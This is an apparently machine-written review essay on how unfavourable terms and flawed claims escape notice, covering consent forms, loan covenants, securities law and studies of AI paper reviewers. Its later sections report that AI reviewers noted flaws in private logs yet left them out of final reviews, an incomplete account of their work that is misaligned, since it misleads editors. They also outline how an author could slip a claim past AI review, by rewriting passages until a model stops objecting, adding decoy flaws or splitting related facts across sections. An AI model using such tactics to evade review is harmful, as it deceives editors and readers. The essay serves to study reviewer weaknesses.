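Researchers have tested how outrageous a term can be before people notice it. *Nobody reads the fine print*, a post on an online forum, quotes an account of an experiment in which students received a three-page consent form. A sentence three-quarters of the way through the long second paragraph suggested that they should not sign. The next two paragraphs described ordinary research procedures, and the fifth contained unacceptable clauses about electric shocks, push-ups and confinement. Eighty-seven of the 91 students signed.

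In *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch invited students to join an invented social network called NameDrop. Its terms of service said that the network would share users' data with their employers and the National Security Agency, a US intelligence service, and that users would hand over their first-born child as payment. Sovern notes in *Students Agree to Give Up First Born Child to Join Social Network* that 543 students took part. Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch report that 98% missed these clauses.

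Rewards don't attract much more attention than threats do. *The No-Reading Problem in Consumer Contract Law* describes how the software company PC Pitstop once put a clause in its licence offering money to users who read it and got in touch. Four months passed before somebody claimed the $1,000 prize.

None of these tests compared a clause in the fifth paragraph with the same clause in the first, so they can't show how much its position mattered. Most people who skip an entire contract will miss an unfavourable term wherever it appears. Some students may also have read the clauses and assumed that nobody would enforce them, particularly in a university study.

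A term in the fine print can still help its author after somebody finds it. In an experiment described in Wilkinson-Ryan (2017), *The Perverse Consequences of Disclosing Standard Terms*, some participants learned that a company policy was a standard term in a contract, and others that it was on the company's website. Participants were more likely to think a harsh policy legally enforceable and morally defensible when it was in the contract, even if a court might reject it either way. Similarly, if a reader eventually finds the exclusion rule on page 27 of the invented tutoring paper, the rule may look more acceptable because it was disclosed.

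### Loan agreements that experts underestimate

Lenders who put millions of dollars into a company have lawyers to read the contract, and most of the relevant terms are standard. Lenders can still miss an unfavourable term if they don't see what it allows in combination with others. *Weak Credit Covenants* (Ivashina and Vallee, 2020) studied this problem in 1,240 credit agreements from 2011 to 2016, most of them for heavily indebted companies.

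Such agreements contain covenants, which restrict what the borrower can do while it owes the money. A typical covenant stops the borrower from pledging the same assets to another lender. Two kinds of exception weaken covenants. A carve-out exempts a type of action in any amount, such as issuing debt that ranks below the existing loan. A deductible permits an otherwise forbidden action up to a set amount. The restaurant chain Outback Steakhouse, for instance, had a deductible that let it take on another $100 million of debt.

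Exceptions were as common as the restrictions. About 92% of the agreements restricted the pledging of assets and 87% restricted new debt, but the average agreement also had 79 carve-outs and the median one had eight deductibles. In the market for these loans, 56% of borrowers had debts of more than five times their annual earnings when they borrowed. If borrowers had fully used an average set of deductibles, 72% would have had debts above that level.

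The clothing retailer J.Crew showed lenders what a borrower could do with such exceptions:

1. Two private equity firms bought J.Crew in 2011. The company had a large loan, and its lenders held a claim on its assets, including the brand, in case it failed to repay.
2. The loan agreement restricted transfers of those assets but contained exceptions. A deductible allowed J.Crew to invest a limited amount in subsidiaries that had not guaranteed the loan. A carve-out then allowed such a subsidiary to pass on what it had received to an "unrestricted subsidiary", a company outside the agreement.
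3. In December 2016, with sales falling and other debts coming due, J.Crew combined the exceptions to move $250 million worth of its brand's intellectual property to an unrestricted subsidiary. The original lenders no longer had a claim on that property.
4. In June 2017, J.Crew sought changes to the loan agreement so that it could issue new debt backed by the brand. Most of the lenders gave in. The price of the existing loan fell by around ten percentage points.
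5. J.Crew used the new debt mainly to replace notes that had ranked behind the original loan. Holders of the new debt now had first claim on the company's most valuable property.

A group of lenders sued over J.Crew's claim to have found a secret "trapdoor" in the agreement. The restructuring was complete by the time the case ended in April 2018. J.Crew filed for bankruptcy two years later.

Ivashina and Vallee then looked at other companies' loans in the 15 days before and after J.Crew's move in June 2017. Loans with the most exceptions lost about half a percentage point of their value, while those with the fewest did not show the same fall. Shares in companies whose loans had many exceptions rose, as expected if investors had realised that shareholders could take value from lenders. The wording of the loan agreements hadn't changed, so investors must have revalued the exceptions.

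The lenders may still have read the agreements. They charged slightly higher interest on loans with more exceptions, so they evidently knew something about the terms. They may have thought a manoeuvre like J.Crew's was unlikely, or failed to notice that two harmless-looking clauses could work together. Ivashina and Vallee suggest that investors looking for higher returns accepted weak terms, and that banks with only a small share in a loan had little reason to study the contract.

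It is also unclear whether the borrowers were burying anything. Financial sponsors told Ivashina and Vallee that even sophisticated borrowers struggle to predict which exceptions will prove useful, so borrowers try to collect as many as they can without paying much more for the loan. J.Crew's exception had been in place for nearly five years before the company used it. Whoever wrote it may not have planned to conceal it, and may only have hoped that lenders would not charge much for one more exception among dozens. The published version of *Weak Credit Covenants* is more cautious about motives than the working paper. Its summary no longer suggests that borrowers exploit the contracts' complexity.

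Software buyers never read the licence, so a clearer explanation inside it would not help them. Lenders, or at least their lawyers, do read the loan agreement but may miss the danger. Rereading it would help them less than asking what a borrower in trouble could do by using all the exceptions together.

### What the law expects of readers

Under the "duty to read" in contract law, someone who signs a contract or clicks "I agree" is generally bound by its terms, including any they never looked at. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), a US appeals court enforced a restriction in a software licence that came inside the box. Bakos and colleagues cite Judge Easterbrook's reasoning that competition among sellers, rather than judges' revisions, protects consumers. Their finding that almost nobody opens a licence weakens that argument.

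Courts can refuse to enforce a term that is grossly unfair or that would take a reasonable buyer by surprise, although buyers seldom win on these grounds. The law also requires some terms to be conspicuous. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, which nearly every US state has adopted for sales of goods, a written contract that excludes the basic warranty that goods are fit for ordinary use must do so conspicuously, for example in capitals or contrasting type. Similarly, the SEC allows a company to report its own measure of profit, but not more prominently than the standard one.

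Marotta-Wurgler's *Does Contract Disclosure Matter?* found that making software licences more prominent hardly increased the number of shoppers who read them. Those who did read them were as likely to buy when the terms were one-sided as when they were fair. *The No-Reading Problem in Consumer Contract Law* proposes a warning box containing only the terms that consumers don't expect. Such a box takes much less effort to read than a complete licence, but somebody has to identify the unexpected terms.

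Securities law is stricter with authors. Under the "buried facts" doctrine that Judge Rosenn described, a company can mislead shareholders by disclosing a fact where they are unlikely to notice or understand it. The Supreme Court considered a closely related question in *Virginia Bankshares v. Sandberg* (1991). A bank's directors had urged minority shareholders to accept $42 a share in a merger, calling the price high and fair. Doris Sandberg, a shareholder, argued that the directors didn't believe this and that the shares were worth much more.

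The Court accepted that true statements elsewhere in a document can sometimes make a misleading one harmless, but only if they discredit it plainly enough. If it takes a financial analyst to spot the conflict, the document is still misleading. By that standard, disclosing the exclusion rule on page 27 would not make the tutoring paper's 12% headline harmless, because a reader would have to reanalyse the data to learn that the rule accounts for the whole difference.

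Sandberg still lost. The bank's majority owner had enough votes to approve the merger without the minority, so the Court held that the misleading statement had not caused the minority shareholders' loss.

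## Where human and AI reviewers direct their criticism

The investors, shoppers and lenders who overlooked unfavourable terms were all people, but AI now also reviews many research papers. An AI reviewer may notice a claim placed where human reviewers rarely look, or vice versa. Ghosh and colleagues compared human and AI reviewers by tracing each criticism to the part of the paper that prompted it.

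### Criticism of the appendix

The study used 2,000 papers. The newest 800 came from four recent conferences on machine learning and language technology, all with appendices of at least 15 pages. Four models reviewed them: OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra and GPT-6.1-Sol, and Anthropic's Claude-Opus-5.5 and Claude-Sonnet-5.5. Each model received a short prompt, like one a busy referee might type, asking for a review in the conference's style. Web search was off and the authors' names were removed. The same model then identified the sections on which it had based each weakness in its review.

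The other 1,200 papers came from earlier years of ICLR. For these, the researchers took one posted review per paper and had GPT-6.1-Sol trace the review's criticisms in the same way. Their main comparison uses only reviews from 2020 to 2023, because referees may have used AI to write later ones.

| | Human reviews, 2020–2023 | AI reviews of ICLR 2027 papers |
|---|---|---|
| Weaknesses that draw on the appendix | 8.4% | 62.0% |
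| Weaknesses that rest on the appendix alone | 4.4% | 14.2% |
| Reviews with any criticism of the appendix | 159 of 800 | all |

The AI figures describe only recent models. Less than 30% of the weaknesses listed by GPT-5 drew on the appendix, compared with around 60–70% for OpenAI's two newer models.

Nearly half of the weaknesses that AI reviewers raised (62.0% minus 14.2%) drew on both the appendix and the main text. For example, one reviewer pointed out that an equation in the main text gave a term a weight of T, while two appendices reported a weight of 1.0. A reviewer that makes such comparisons might connect the exclusion rule on page 27 of the invented tutoring paper with the 12% difference in the abstract.

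Presentation accounted for 32.2% of human referees' appendix-related criticisms, but only 2.1% of AI reviewers'. Some human referees objected that authors had moved essential explanations or procedures out of the main text, which is close to objecting that a claim was buried. An AI reviewer might question an exclusion rule in an appendix without objecting that the main text omits it.

Ghosh and colleagues say the AI criticisms concern technical details and rarely engage with a paper's core idea. But in their own counts, human criticisms of appendices addressed the core idea about as rarely (1.7%, compared with 1.4% for AI). Technical details can also matter, as the exclusion rule does.

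Human reviewers directed most of their criticism at the first five pages, where authors usually set out the problem, the main idea and the method. Their criticism declined through the appendix and almost disappeared in the last pages. AI reviewers almost never criticised the opening pages. They concentrated on pages 6 and 7, which mostly contain results, and on the appendix, even beyond page 30. Of the human reviews, this comparison includes only those with at least one criticism of the appendix, so it exaggerates how much attention human reviewers usually give to late pages.

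### Whether this is a bias

Appendices are often longer than the main text, which may explain the pattern that Ghosh and colleagues call a bias towards the appendix. In a paper with 10 pages of main text and 20 of appendix, a reviewer who criticised every page equally would draw two-thirds of all weaknesses from the appendix, slightly more than the AI reviewers' 62.0%.

Dividing by length gives a fairer comparison. In a paper with 20 appendix pages and 10 main pages, AI reviewers direct 3.1% of their weaknesses at each appendix page (62.0 ÷ 20) and 3.8% at each main page (38.0 ÷ 10), a ratio of about 0.8. For human referees the figures are 0.42% and 9.16%, a ratio of about 0.05.

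This calculation credits the appendix with every weakness that draws on both parts. The ratios change a great deal if those weaknesses count differently:

| Where weaknesses that draw on both parts count | AI ratio | Human ratio | AI ratio ÷ human ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appendix | 0.82 | 0.046 | 18 |
| Half to each part | 0.31 | 0.034 | 9 |
| Main text | 0.08 | 0.023 | 4 |

On all three definitions, AI reviewers criticise an appendix page less than a main page, but they spread their criticism more evenly than human reviewers do. The AI ratio in the first row also depends on the assumed appendix length. It would be 1.1 with a 15-page appendix, the shortest allowed in the AI sample, and 0.5 with a 30-page appendix. It is therefore fair to call the pattern "bias" only if the standard is human practice or the importance of each part.

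Ghosh and colleagues argue that a good reviewer gives most weight to the main text because it carries the paper's contribution, and that a review full of points about the appendix does little to help the authors. This makes sense for minor slips, but an author who buries a claim in the appendix is relying on reviewers to give the appendix less weight.

The size of the gap between people and models is uncertain. The researchers used different papers from different years for the two sets of reviews because the models had probably seen the older papers and their reviews in training. The older papers needed only ten pages of appendix to qualify, which may have lowered the human share. But appendix length can't explain most of the gap, since even with a ten-page appendix the human ratio in the first row would be only 0.09.

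Using a model to trace the criticisms adds another source of error, and a brief human remark is harder to trace than a detailed AI one. The researchers checked a sample by hand but don't give an error rate. They also didn't check whether the criticisms were correct, so a high attention share for the appendix could include many false positives.

### The change in posted reviews

In each year from 2020 to 2024, between 6% and 10.5% of the weaknesses in posted ICLR reviews drew on the appendix. The share rose to 11.3% in 2025 and 27.6% in 2026, by which time referees could use GPT-6-Astra and Claude-Opus-5.5. Ghosh and colleagues suggest that referees were using AI tools that read appendices more closely, rather than reading them more closely themselves.

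By a rough calculation, about 36% of the weaknesses in the 2026 reviews would have to come from AI to explain the rise, if people's own criticisms still drew on the appendix 8.4% of the time and AI criticisms did so 62.0% of the time. That is plausible, because a detector had flagged about a fifth of the previous year's reviews as entirely AI-generated, and other referees probably used AI for part of their work. But the timing alone doesn't prove that AI caused the rise, because the papers reviewed in 2026 also had to have longer appendices than those from 2020 to 2023, which could account for some of it.

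A randomised experiment at ICML 2026, another large machine-learning conference, might have provided better evidence. In *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026) studied papers whose authors were willing to let referees use AI. They randomly moved 1,686 of these papers to a policy that banned it. The other 15,191 stayed under a policy that allowed referees to use AI to understand papers and polish reviews, but not to judge the work. Referees under both policies were told to read the whole body of a paper, "but not necessarily appendices".

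The policy made almost no difference to decisions or scores. The conference accepted 27.0% of papers under the ban and 26.5% under the permissive policy, and the average scores were 3.31 and 3.32 out of 6. Reviews were about 7% longer under the permissive policy. In a second comparison, the researchers randomly assigned referees to a policy and compared their reviews of the same 940 papers. They again found near-zero differences in scores and slightly longer reviews where AI was allowed.

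The reported outcomes don't show which parts of a paper referees read or criticised, so the experiment can't confirm or rule out a shift towards the appendix. The two policies also differed less in practice than their written rules did. In a later survey, 22.5% of referees under the ban admitted using AI. Under the permissive policy, 40.7% said they had used it to check technical correctness, which the rules didn't mention, and 14.8% to identify strengths or weaknesses, which the rules prohibited.

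The same reviews could still provide a better test. Researchers could match each weakness the reviews raise to a section of the paper, as Ghosh and colleagues did, and then compare papers that were assigned different AI policies by chance. Because so many referees ignored the rules, the comparison would measure the effect of allowing AI rather than of using it.

### When software leaves pages out

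An AI reviewer may miss a page because the software around the model never delivers it, as can happen when Codex cuts the middle out of a long file. Suppose a 40-page paper has 1,000 tokens on each page and Codex keeps 10,000 tokens, half from each end. The model first receives pages 1 to 5 and 36 to 40, with the number of missing tokens noted in between. The gap covers most of the results and most of the appendix, including page 27.

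The model then has to choose which missing pages to request. Ghosh and colleagues had GPT-6-Astra review 100 papers in four ways: through Codex, through the web interface, from a PDF sent directly to the model, and from the full extracted text. In all four, more than half of the weaknesses drew on the appendix. The output limit therefore doesn't explain the emphasis on appendices, and it evidently didn't stop the model from using them. However, an overall percentage can't show whether the model skipped a particular page.

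Other systems leave pages out by design. In *PRAIB*, Żurawicki, Farganus and colleagues (2026) truncated every paper in their benchmark of AI reviewers at 50,000 tokens. They reasoned that this usually removes only the later parts of the appendix, which referees generally don't have to read.

In *Beyond Imitation*, Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026) built a reviewing system whose main model reads up to ten pages of main text and a smaller model's summary of the appendix, but not the appendix itself. They chose this design partly because they had noticed that models understand long inputs less well. The tutoring paper's exclusion rule would therefore reach the main model only if the summary included it. An author who knew that a conference used such a system could expect a rule on page 27 to be almost as safe from the AI reviewer's scrutiny as from a human's.

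### What reviewers criticise

People and models also raise different subjects. Shin, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Evaluating the Paper Reviewing Capability of Large Language Models*, compared eight older models with experts on 676 rejected ICLR papers. They took the experts' points from meta-reviews, in which a senior reviewer explains the decision, so many of these criticisms were probably important.

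Human and AI reviewers both focused their criticisms on technical validity, the models more so. The models often praised papers for novelty and rarely criticised them for lacking it. On a measure where 1 means perfect agreement, three of the models scored between 0.81 and 0.86 for criticisms of experiments, but 0.16 to 0.20 for criticisms of the problem a paper set out to solve. Agreement is harder to achieve on rarer criticisms, which may explain part of that difference.

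Zhu, Xiong and colleagues (2025) found a different pattern for novelty in *When Your Reviewer is an LLM*, where they had GPT-5-mini review 1,441 papers and sorted its comments and those of human referees by theme. Novelty made up 29% of the strengths listed by the referees and 17% of those listed by the model, but less than 5% of the weaknesses listed by either. Among weaknesses, the larger gap was in clarity of presentation, which accounted for 24% of those listed by the referees and 5% of those listed by the model. The model put more emphasis on technical implementation, at 31% compared with 24%.

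The choice of papers may explain some of the disagreement. Shin and colleagues looked only at rejected papers and at criticisms a senior reviewer had singled out, and lack of novelty is a common reason for rejection. Zhu and colleagues included accepted papers and every weakness referees listed. They also counted complaints about missing related work under clarity, although such complaints are often about novelty.

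A later study of 12 models, *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), found that nearly all of them devoted a smaller share of their criticisms to clarity than human reviewers did. GPT-5.4's share was 15 percentage points lower. Several models put more emphasis on whether a paper gave enough detail for others to reproduce the work.

The gap between human and AI reviewers in how often they criticize novelty varies more between models. Teo and colleagues used newer models to repeat Shin and colleagues' comparison, and measured how far each model's mix of criticisms departed from the human mix, with 0 meaning no difference. For the qualities that reviewers found lacking, such as validity, novelty or clarity, GPT-5.1 scored 0.49, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro both scored about 0.09. An author who wanted to exploit a model's neglect of novelty would need to know which model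 the reviewer was using.

*How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez, 2026) groups the weaknesses that people and three models listed for 300 ICLR papers into 14 themes. The models, which included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, more often criticized missing comparisons with existing methods, while people more often raised computing costs. Novelty was among the themes they shared. Computing cost is a practical matter, and a missing comparison can bear directly on whether a method is an advance, so the common summary that people judge ideas while models check experiments is too simple.

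### Framing and the length of reviews

In *Beyond Human-Likeness*, Yang, Thelwall and He (2026) provide the most direct measure of attention to framing. They used a model to classify the weaknesses in reviews of 11,560 ICLR papers. On average, 45.1% of the weaknesses in human reviews concerned a paper's concepts, contribution, significance or acknowledgement of its own limits, compared with 37.9% in reviews by Gemma3-27B, a fairly small open model.

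Yang and colleagues also tried a prompt that put more emphasis on a paper's importance and contribution. In a sample of 600 papers, it raised the model's share from 37.7% to 40.6%, closing less than half of the gap with people, whose share was 44.6%. But the gap was modest to begin with, and the model that classified the weaknesses agreed only moderately with human labels.

Framing accounts for a smaller share of the criticisms in AI reviews, but each AI review can still contain more of them because it is longer. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) found that GPT-5's reviews of ICLR papers averaged 3,447 words, compared with 454 for human reviews. In the reviews that Yang and colleagues studied, each AI review listed about 13.5 weaknesses and each human review about 6.9. Multiplying these counts by the shares gives roughly five criticisms of framing per AI review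 and three per human review. Each paper had about four human reviews, so people still raised more in total.

Both the share and the number of criticisms about framing may affect what an editor notices. An editor who reads every point in a long AI review would see more criticism of framing than in one human review, but one who looks only for the main theme may conclude that the experiments are weak and that no reviewer challenged the premise.

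### Different places to hide

Human referees examine the late part of the appendix least. Both the attention shares and referees' own accounts of the supplementary material they read support this. Referees' habits changed little between 2020 and 2024, so an author can predict them fairly well.

Current AI reviewers seem to examine a paper's framing least: why the problem matters, whether the idea is new and what the result would mean if it were true. The evidence for this is weaker. The page-by-page comparison shows a large gap on the opening pages, but a model that objects to an overstated introduction may cite the experiments that fail to support it instead of the introduction itself. The studies of subject matter show smaller gaps and mostly tested older models. The change from GPT-5 to GPT-6-Astra also shows that an author's knowledge of AI reviewers can become outdated when a new model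 arrives.

An AI reviewer could therefore miss a claim that is prominently placed. Suppose the tutoring researchers write on page 1 that their programme would close the gap between rich and poor pupils nationwide, although all 400 pupils came from one city and the study never compared rich and poor. A human referee would probably challenge that claim. An AI reviewer might list a dozen problems with the statistics and data processing, including the exclusion rule, without mentioning it. If the referee then submitted the AI reviewer's list instead of reading the paper, the claim could go unchallenged in a review under a person's name.

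## Tests of AI reviewers with planted errors

An AI reviewer can list many criticisms of an appendix and still miss its one serious flaw. In recent tests with planted errors, detection rates ranged from about 1% to 81%. Differences in models and instructions explain much of that range.

### 357 errors in 30 papers

Zubeldia and colleagues planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers, 15 in astrophysics and 15 in machine learning. They compared twelve reviewing systems:

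- GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each worked alone, with either a short or a long prompt. The short prompt was one sentence asking for a referee report. The long one had 978 lines of instructions for checking the mathematics, numbers, citations and general soundness of a paper.
- Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, also worked with either a short or a long prompt. It used Claude Opus 4.7 and could run programs and download other papers.
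- Three of the systems were reviewing tools that anyone can use.
- Skepthical, the researchers' own system, combines models from three companies. It checks equations and calculations with software and compares claims about earlier work with the cited papers.

| System | Prompt | Errors found, astrophysics | Errors found, machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skepthical | its own | 70.6% | 76.7% |
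| GPT-5.5 | long | 61.3% | 81.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | short | 60.5% | 63.9% |
| Claude Code | long | 61.0% | 73.3% |
| Claude Code | short | 28.8% | 34.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | long | 53.3% | 72.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | short | 36.7% | 43.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | long | 37.3% | 51.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | short | 11.9% | 11.1% |
| Stanford Agentic Reviewer | its own | 40.7% | not tested |
| PaperAudit-Bench detector | its own | 2.3% | 2.8% |
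| OpenReviewer-8B | its own | 1.1% | 1.7% |

In both fields, GPT-5.5 found about 50 percentage points more of the errors than Gemini when both used the same short prompt. The long prompt cut that gap to 24 points in astrophysics and 30 in machine learning, mainly because Gemini found more errors with it.

Skepthical's lead over GPT-5.5 with the long prompt is statistically significant in astrophysics, while GPT-5.5's lead in machine learning is not. But with a more concise version of the long prompt, GPT-5.5 found 68.9% of the errors in astrophysics, too close to Skepthical's 70.6% to tell which is better. The benchmark may also favour Skepthical and the long prompt, because its four types of error match the four kinds of check that both include.

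The prompt affected whether Claude Code used its tools. It wrote and ran 21 programs to check the astrophysics papers when given the long prompt but none when given the short one, although it had the same tools both times.

### Citations and false alarms

Most systems were weakest on citation errors, such as a sentence that reverses what an earlier paper concluded. A reviewer who reads only the submission may be unable to notice such an error. In astrophysics, Skepthical found 46.7% of the citation errors, and no other system found more than 26.7%. Skepthical always opened the cited papers, while Claude Code could have downloaded them but never did.

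In machine learning, Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each found 58% to 60% of the citation errors with the long prompt, slightly more than Skepthical's 53.3%. Zubeldia and colleagues suggest that the models knew that literature well enough to recognise many of the errors. An AI reviewer may therefore be less likely to catch a false claim about an obscure source than one about a famous paper.

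False positives, counted as a share of the problems a system reported in unaltered papers, were fairly rare. Leaving aside the two small open models, OpenReviewer-8B and the PaperAudit-Bench detector, every system had a rate below 9% in astrophysics. In machine learning the rate was below 10% for most systems, but between 11.5% and 22.7% for the three single models with the long prompt. Skepthical's rates were 2.8% and 4.0%.

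Objections to the mathematics were much less reliable than the rest. Among the stronger systems, 30% of mathematical objections were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning, compared with 3% of general objections. An editor who learns to discount an AI reviewer's mathematical objections may also dismiss the correct ones.

The benchmark provides little evidence about long appendices, because Zubeldia and colleagues used only papers of up to 20 pages. The invented tutoring paper, with its exclusion rule on page 27, would have been too long to include. The Stanford reviewer reads only the first 15 pages of any paper, so it could not find that rule. The researchers also checked their language-model judges against a person on only one paper.

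### A test with much lower detection rates

Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, reports far worse results. Two older open models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, reviewed 55 machine-learning papers containing 145 planted errors. They found 12.1% of the errors when given an ordinary request for a review, and 22.2% when given a verification prompt with instructions to compare the abstract's numbers with the results and the text with the figures.

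The models' age can't be the whole explanation, because the much newer Gemini 3.1 Pro did no better with the short prompt in the other benchmark. Instructions added 25 points for Gemini in astrophysics and 40 in machine learning, compared with 10 for the older models. But Gemini's instructions were far longer, and the two studies planted different errors, so the effects of model and prompt are hard to separate.

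Both studies show that asking a model to review a paper does not reliably make it check for errors. They probably also overstate how much instructions would help with an unexpected flaw. Alharbi's verification prompt named the comparisons that would expose many of the planted errors, but someone looking for a buried claim doesn't know which comparison to ask for.

Detection varied with the type of error. Given only the text, Pixtral-Large caught 67% of invalid statistical claims, such as a "significant" improvement with a p-value of 0.08. Neither model caught any reversed trends, such as a statement that accuracy falls with depth in a paper whose tables show it rising. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) found a similar difference when it tested four ways of reviewing AI-written work. Models caught 40% to 50% of planted factual errors but only 9% to 18% of contextual ones.

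Alharbi's models found fewer errors and gave higher scores when they received the figures as well as the text. When they received only the text, half of their reviews described figures they had not been given. A criticism that mentions a figure is therefore weak evidence that the model examined that figure, which is a problem for any study that uses the content of reviews to measure attention.

### Errors in central claims

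Some planted errors are too small to affect a decision about a paper. *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) used only errors that undermine a central claim. GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro picked a claim from a published machine-learning paper and rewrote one or more passages so that the claim no longer held. Five models searched 713 altered papers, each with one planted error. They could return up to ten suspicious passages per paper, with the most serious first.

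GPT-5 did best, listing the error among its ten passages in 39.1% of papers, among its first three in 19.2%, and first in 9.0%. An editor who checked only the first three passages would miss about half of the errors GPT-5 found.

Xi and colleagues deliberately made the test hard by discarding errors that looked easy to find. They also had the model that wrote each error search the altered paper in a fresh session, and discarded the error if the model found it. Only 7% of GPT-5's errors passed these filters. An author could similarly rewrite a weak passage until a model stopped objecting, without adding hidden instructions to the paper.

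A passage that gets through one check could still be caught by another. When GPT-5 searched papers for errors that it had written and then missed during filtering, it found 30.9% of them. Part of the improvement may come from the final scoring, which was more lenient.

Dycke and Gurevych (2025), in *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, planted errors in the reasoning that connects a paper's results to its conclusions. Some edits presented a correlation as a cause, reversed cause and effect, or removed a condition from a finding. Others added an unsupported result to a conclusion or weakened a result that a conclusion relied on. Removing a condition is close to what happens in the tutoring paper, whose headline omits the exclusion rule.

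Researchers compared AI reviews of original papers with AI reviews of versions containing planted errors. They expected the altered versions to receive lower scores, more negative comments and more criticism of their soundness, but the edits had no significant effect. This comparison could miss an AI reviewer that spotted the error but mentioned it only briefly, since one sentence might barely change the review's tone or score.

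### Found but not reported

In *ProReviewer*, Fang, Feng and Gurevych (2026) reused altered copies of 115 of those papers and counted how often a review named the planted flaw. The best existing method did so 21% of the time. Their system, also called ProReviewer, reached 27% with a much smaller model. It reads a paper in pieces and keeps a log of claims, questions and findings, which it uses to decide what to read next.

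Fang and colleagues used ProReviewer's log to examine how it missed errors, looking at 50 missed errors of each type. In about half of the cases with an altered result, the system had not compared the number with the relevant table or figure. In 44% of the cases with an altered conclusion, it noted the problem in its log but left it out of the final review. In one such case, it marked a conclusion as overstated in the log but mentioned only missing comparisons and limited experiments in the review.

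For altered conclusions, ProReviewer's reviews named 27% of the flaws. If the sample is typical, it noted another 0.44 × 73%, or 32%, without reporting them. It therefore noticed about 59% of the flaws but reported fewer than half of those. The formula for catching a flaw needs a third factor:

P(reported) = P(examined) × P(found, given examined) × P(reported, given found)

For this type of flaw, the last factor is about 27/59, or 0.46. If ProReviewer only read more closely, its reviews would still omit more than half of the flaws it noticed.

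If a review has room for only some of a paper's flaws, an author might keep a serious one out of it by leaving several harmless ones in plain view. In a related test, Zubeldia and colleagues found that severe errors in a paper had no measurable effect on whether AI reviewers reported its other errors. But almost all their altered papers contained four errors, so they could not compare these with papers that had only one.

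### Errors in published papers

Tests with planted errors don't show how many real mistakes get past human referees. *To Err Is Human* used an AI checker based on GPT-5 to search 2,500 published machine-learning papers for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas or text that contradicts a table. The checker flagged an average of 4.7 mistakes per paper and at least one in 99.2% of papers.

The researchers confirmed 263 of the 316 flags they checked, or 83.2%. The checker also found 60.0% of the 90 mistakes the researchers planted. If both rates apply to all the papers, the average paper contains about 3.9 real mistakes that the checker found (4.7 flags × 0.832) and about 6.5 in total (3.9 ÷ 0.6). This estimate is rough because the planted mistakes were in copies of only five papers and may have been easier or harder to find than real ones.

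Most of the mistakes were minor, but the checker flagged at least one potentially substantive mistake, meaning one that might change a result or its interpretation, in 24% to 36% of papers, depending on the venue. Judging importance was harder than finding mistakes. Of the 263 confirmed mistakes, people classed 86 as substantive and the checker classed 76 as substantive, but only 62 were in both groups.

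The average number of flagged mistakes in NeurIPS papers rose from 3.8 in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025. The number also rose when the checker read only the first ten pages of each paper, so the increase is not fully explained by appendices, which NeurIPS required to be in the same file as the main text only towards the end of that period.

If a typical paper contains several honest mistakes, an editor who finds a false statement in an appendix has little reason to suspect that the author put it there deliberately.

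### When each agent reads only a part

In a partitioned review, several AI agents each read only part of a document, and the system merges their reports. The merged review can miss contradictions between distant sections, even if every agent reads its own sections perfectly.

Fukui (2026), in *A Universal Cliff and a Design Fingerprint*, gives the example of a software agreement that caps the compensation one side must pay at 200%. A distant section contains a carve-out that removes the cap for data breaches. Suppose, for illustration, that the cap is 200% of a $1 million annual fee, and that the two clauses are in sections 3 and 8. The review could go wrong as follows:

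1. One agent reads sections 3 and 4. It sees an ordinary cap and reports that liability cannot exceed $2 million.
2. Another agent reads sections 7 and 8. It sees unlimited liability for data breaches, but doesn't know that the contract promises a cap elsewhere, so it reports no contradiction.
3. The merged report tells the client that the contract limits liability to $2 million.
4. The client signs. A data breach then causes $30 million in losses, and the client owes the full amount.

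Neither clause is a mistake by itself, and each agent describes its own sections accurately. An agent that read both could warn the client that the cap doesn't apply to what may be the largest risk.

Fukui planted four such contradictions in each of four documents and tested ten model configurations. In each test, either one agent read the whole document or five agents each read different sections without being told about the others. Nine of the ten configurations found 62% to 79% of the contradictions with one agent, but only 0% to 26% with five. The tenth, Llama 3.3 70B, found few even when one agent read the whole document.

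The section labels in the five agents' assignments came from an earlier study and did not match these documents, so the agents might have missed contradictions because their assignments were confusing, rather than because each saw only part of the document.

Fukui corrected the labels for two of the documents and divided the sections so that the two sides of each contradiction went to different agents. In this re-run, one agent using Claude Opus 4.7 found 70 of 80 contradictions (87.5%), while five agents found 12 (15.0%). Confusing labels therefore can't explain most of the drop, although the re-run covers only one model and two documents.

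The scoring may exaggerate the drop somewhat. The scoring model received only the first 8,000 characters of each report, so it would have missed any contradiction mentioned later. The design also had no final agent to check the merged report against the whole document. Using several agents isn't necessarily harmful. Skepthical also uses several, but it divides the work by type of check instead of by section.

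In the main experiment, Opus 4.7 with five agents found 26% of the contradictions when it used extended reasoning, which lets a model work through a problem at length before answering, and 14% when it didn't. In one of those runs, as with ProReviewer, some of the evidence was in an agent's private notes but not in the review. The agent had written that several clauses in different sections all favoured the same party, but the final report mentioned none of the four planted contradictions.

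Scattering related facts across a document, one of the accounting boards' examples of obscuring, could therefore work especially well against a system that reviews the document in separate parts. Repeating the review would help little if the system divided the document the same way each time.

### Position in a long document

*Distractor-Aware Truncation* (2026) cites Liu and colleagues as having shown that models retrieve information less reliably from the middle of a long input than from either end. Researchers have called this problem "lost in the middle" since 2023.

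Some recent models still do worse on material in the middle of a long input. *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) tested nine models on school mathematics problems surrounded by other text. When the problem was in the middle of an input of about 8,000 tokens, a Qwen model solved 4% of problems, MiMo-v2-Flash 22% and Kimi K2.5 40%. Adding a copy of the problem at the end brought all nine models to within four points of their accuracy for problems placed only at the end. At about 64,000 tokens, the extra copy fully restored accuracy for two of the four models tested, but the other two remained 10 and 12 points short.

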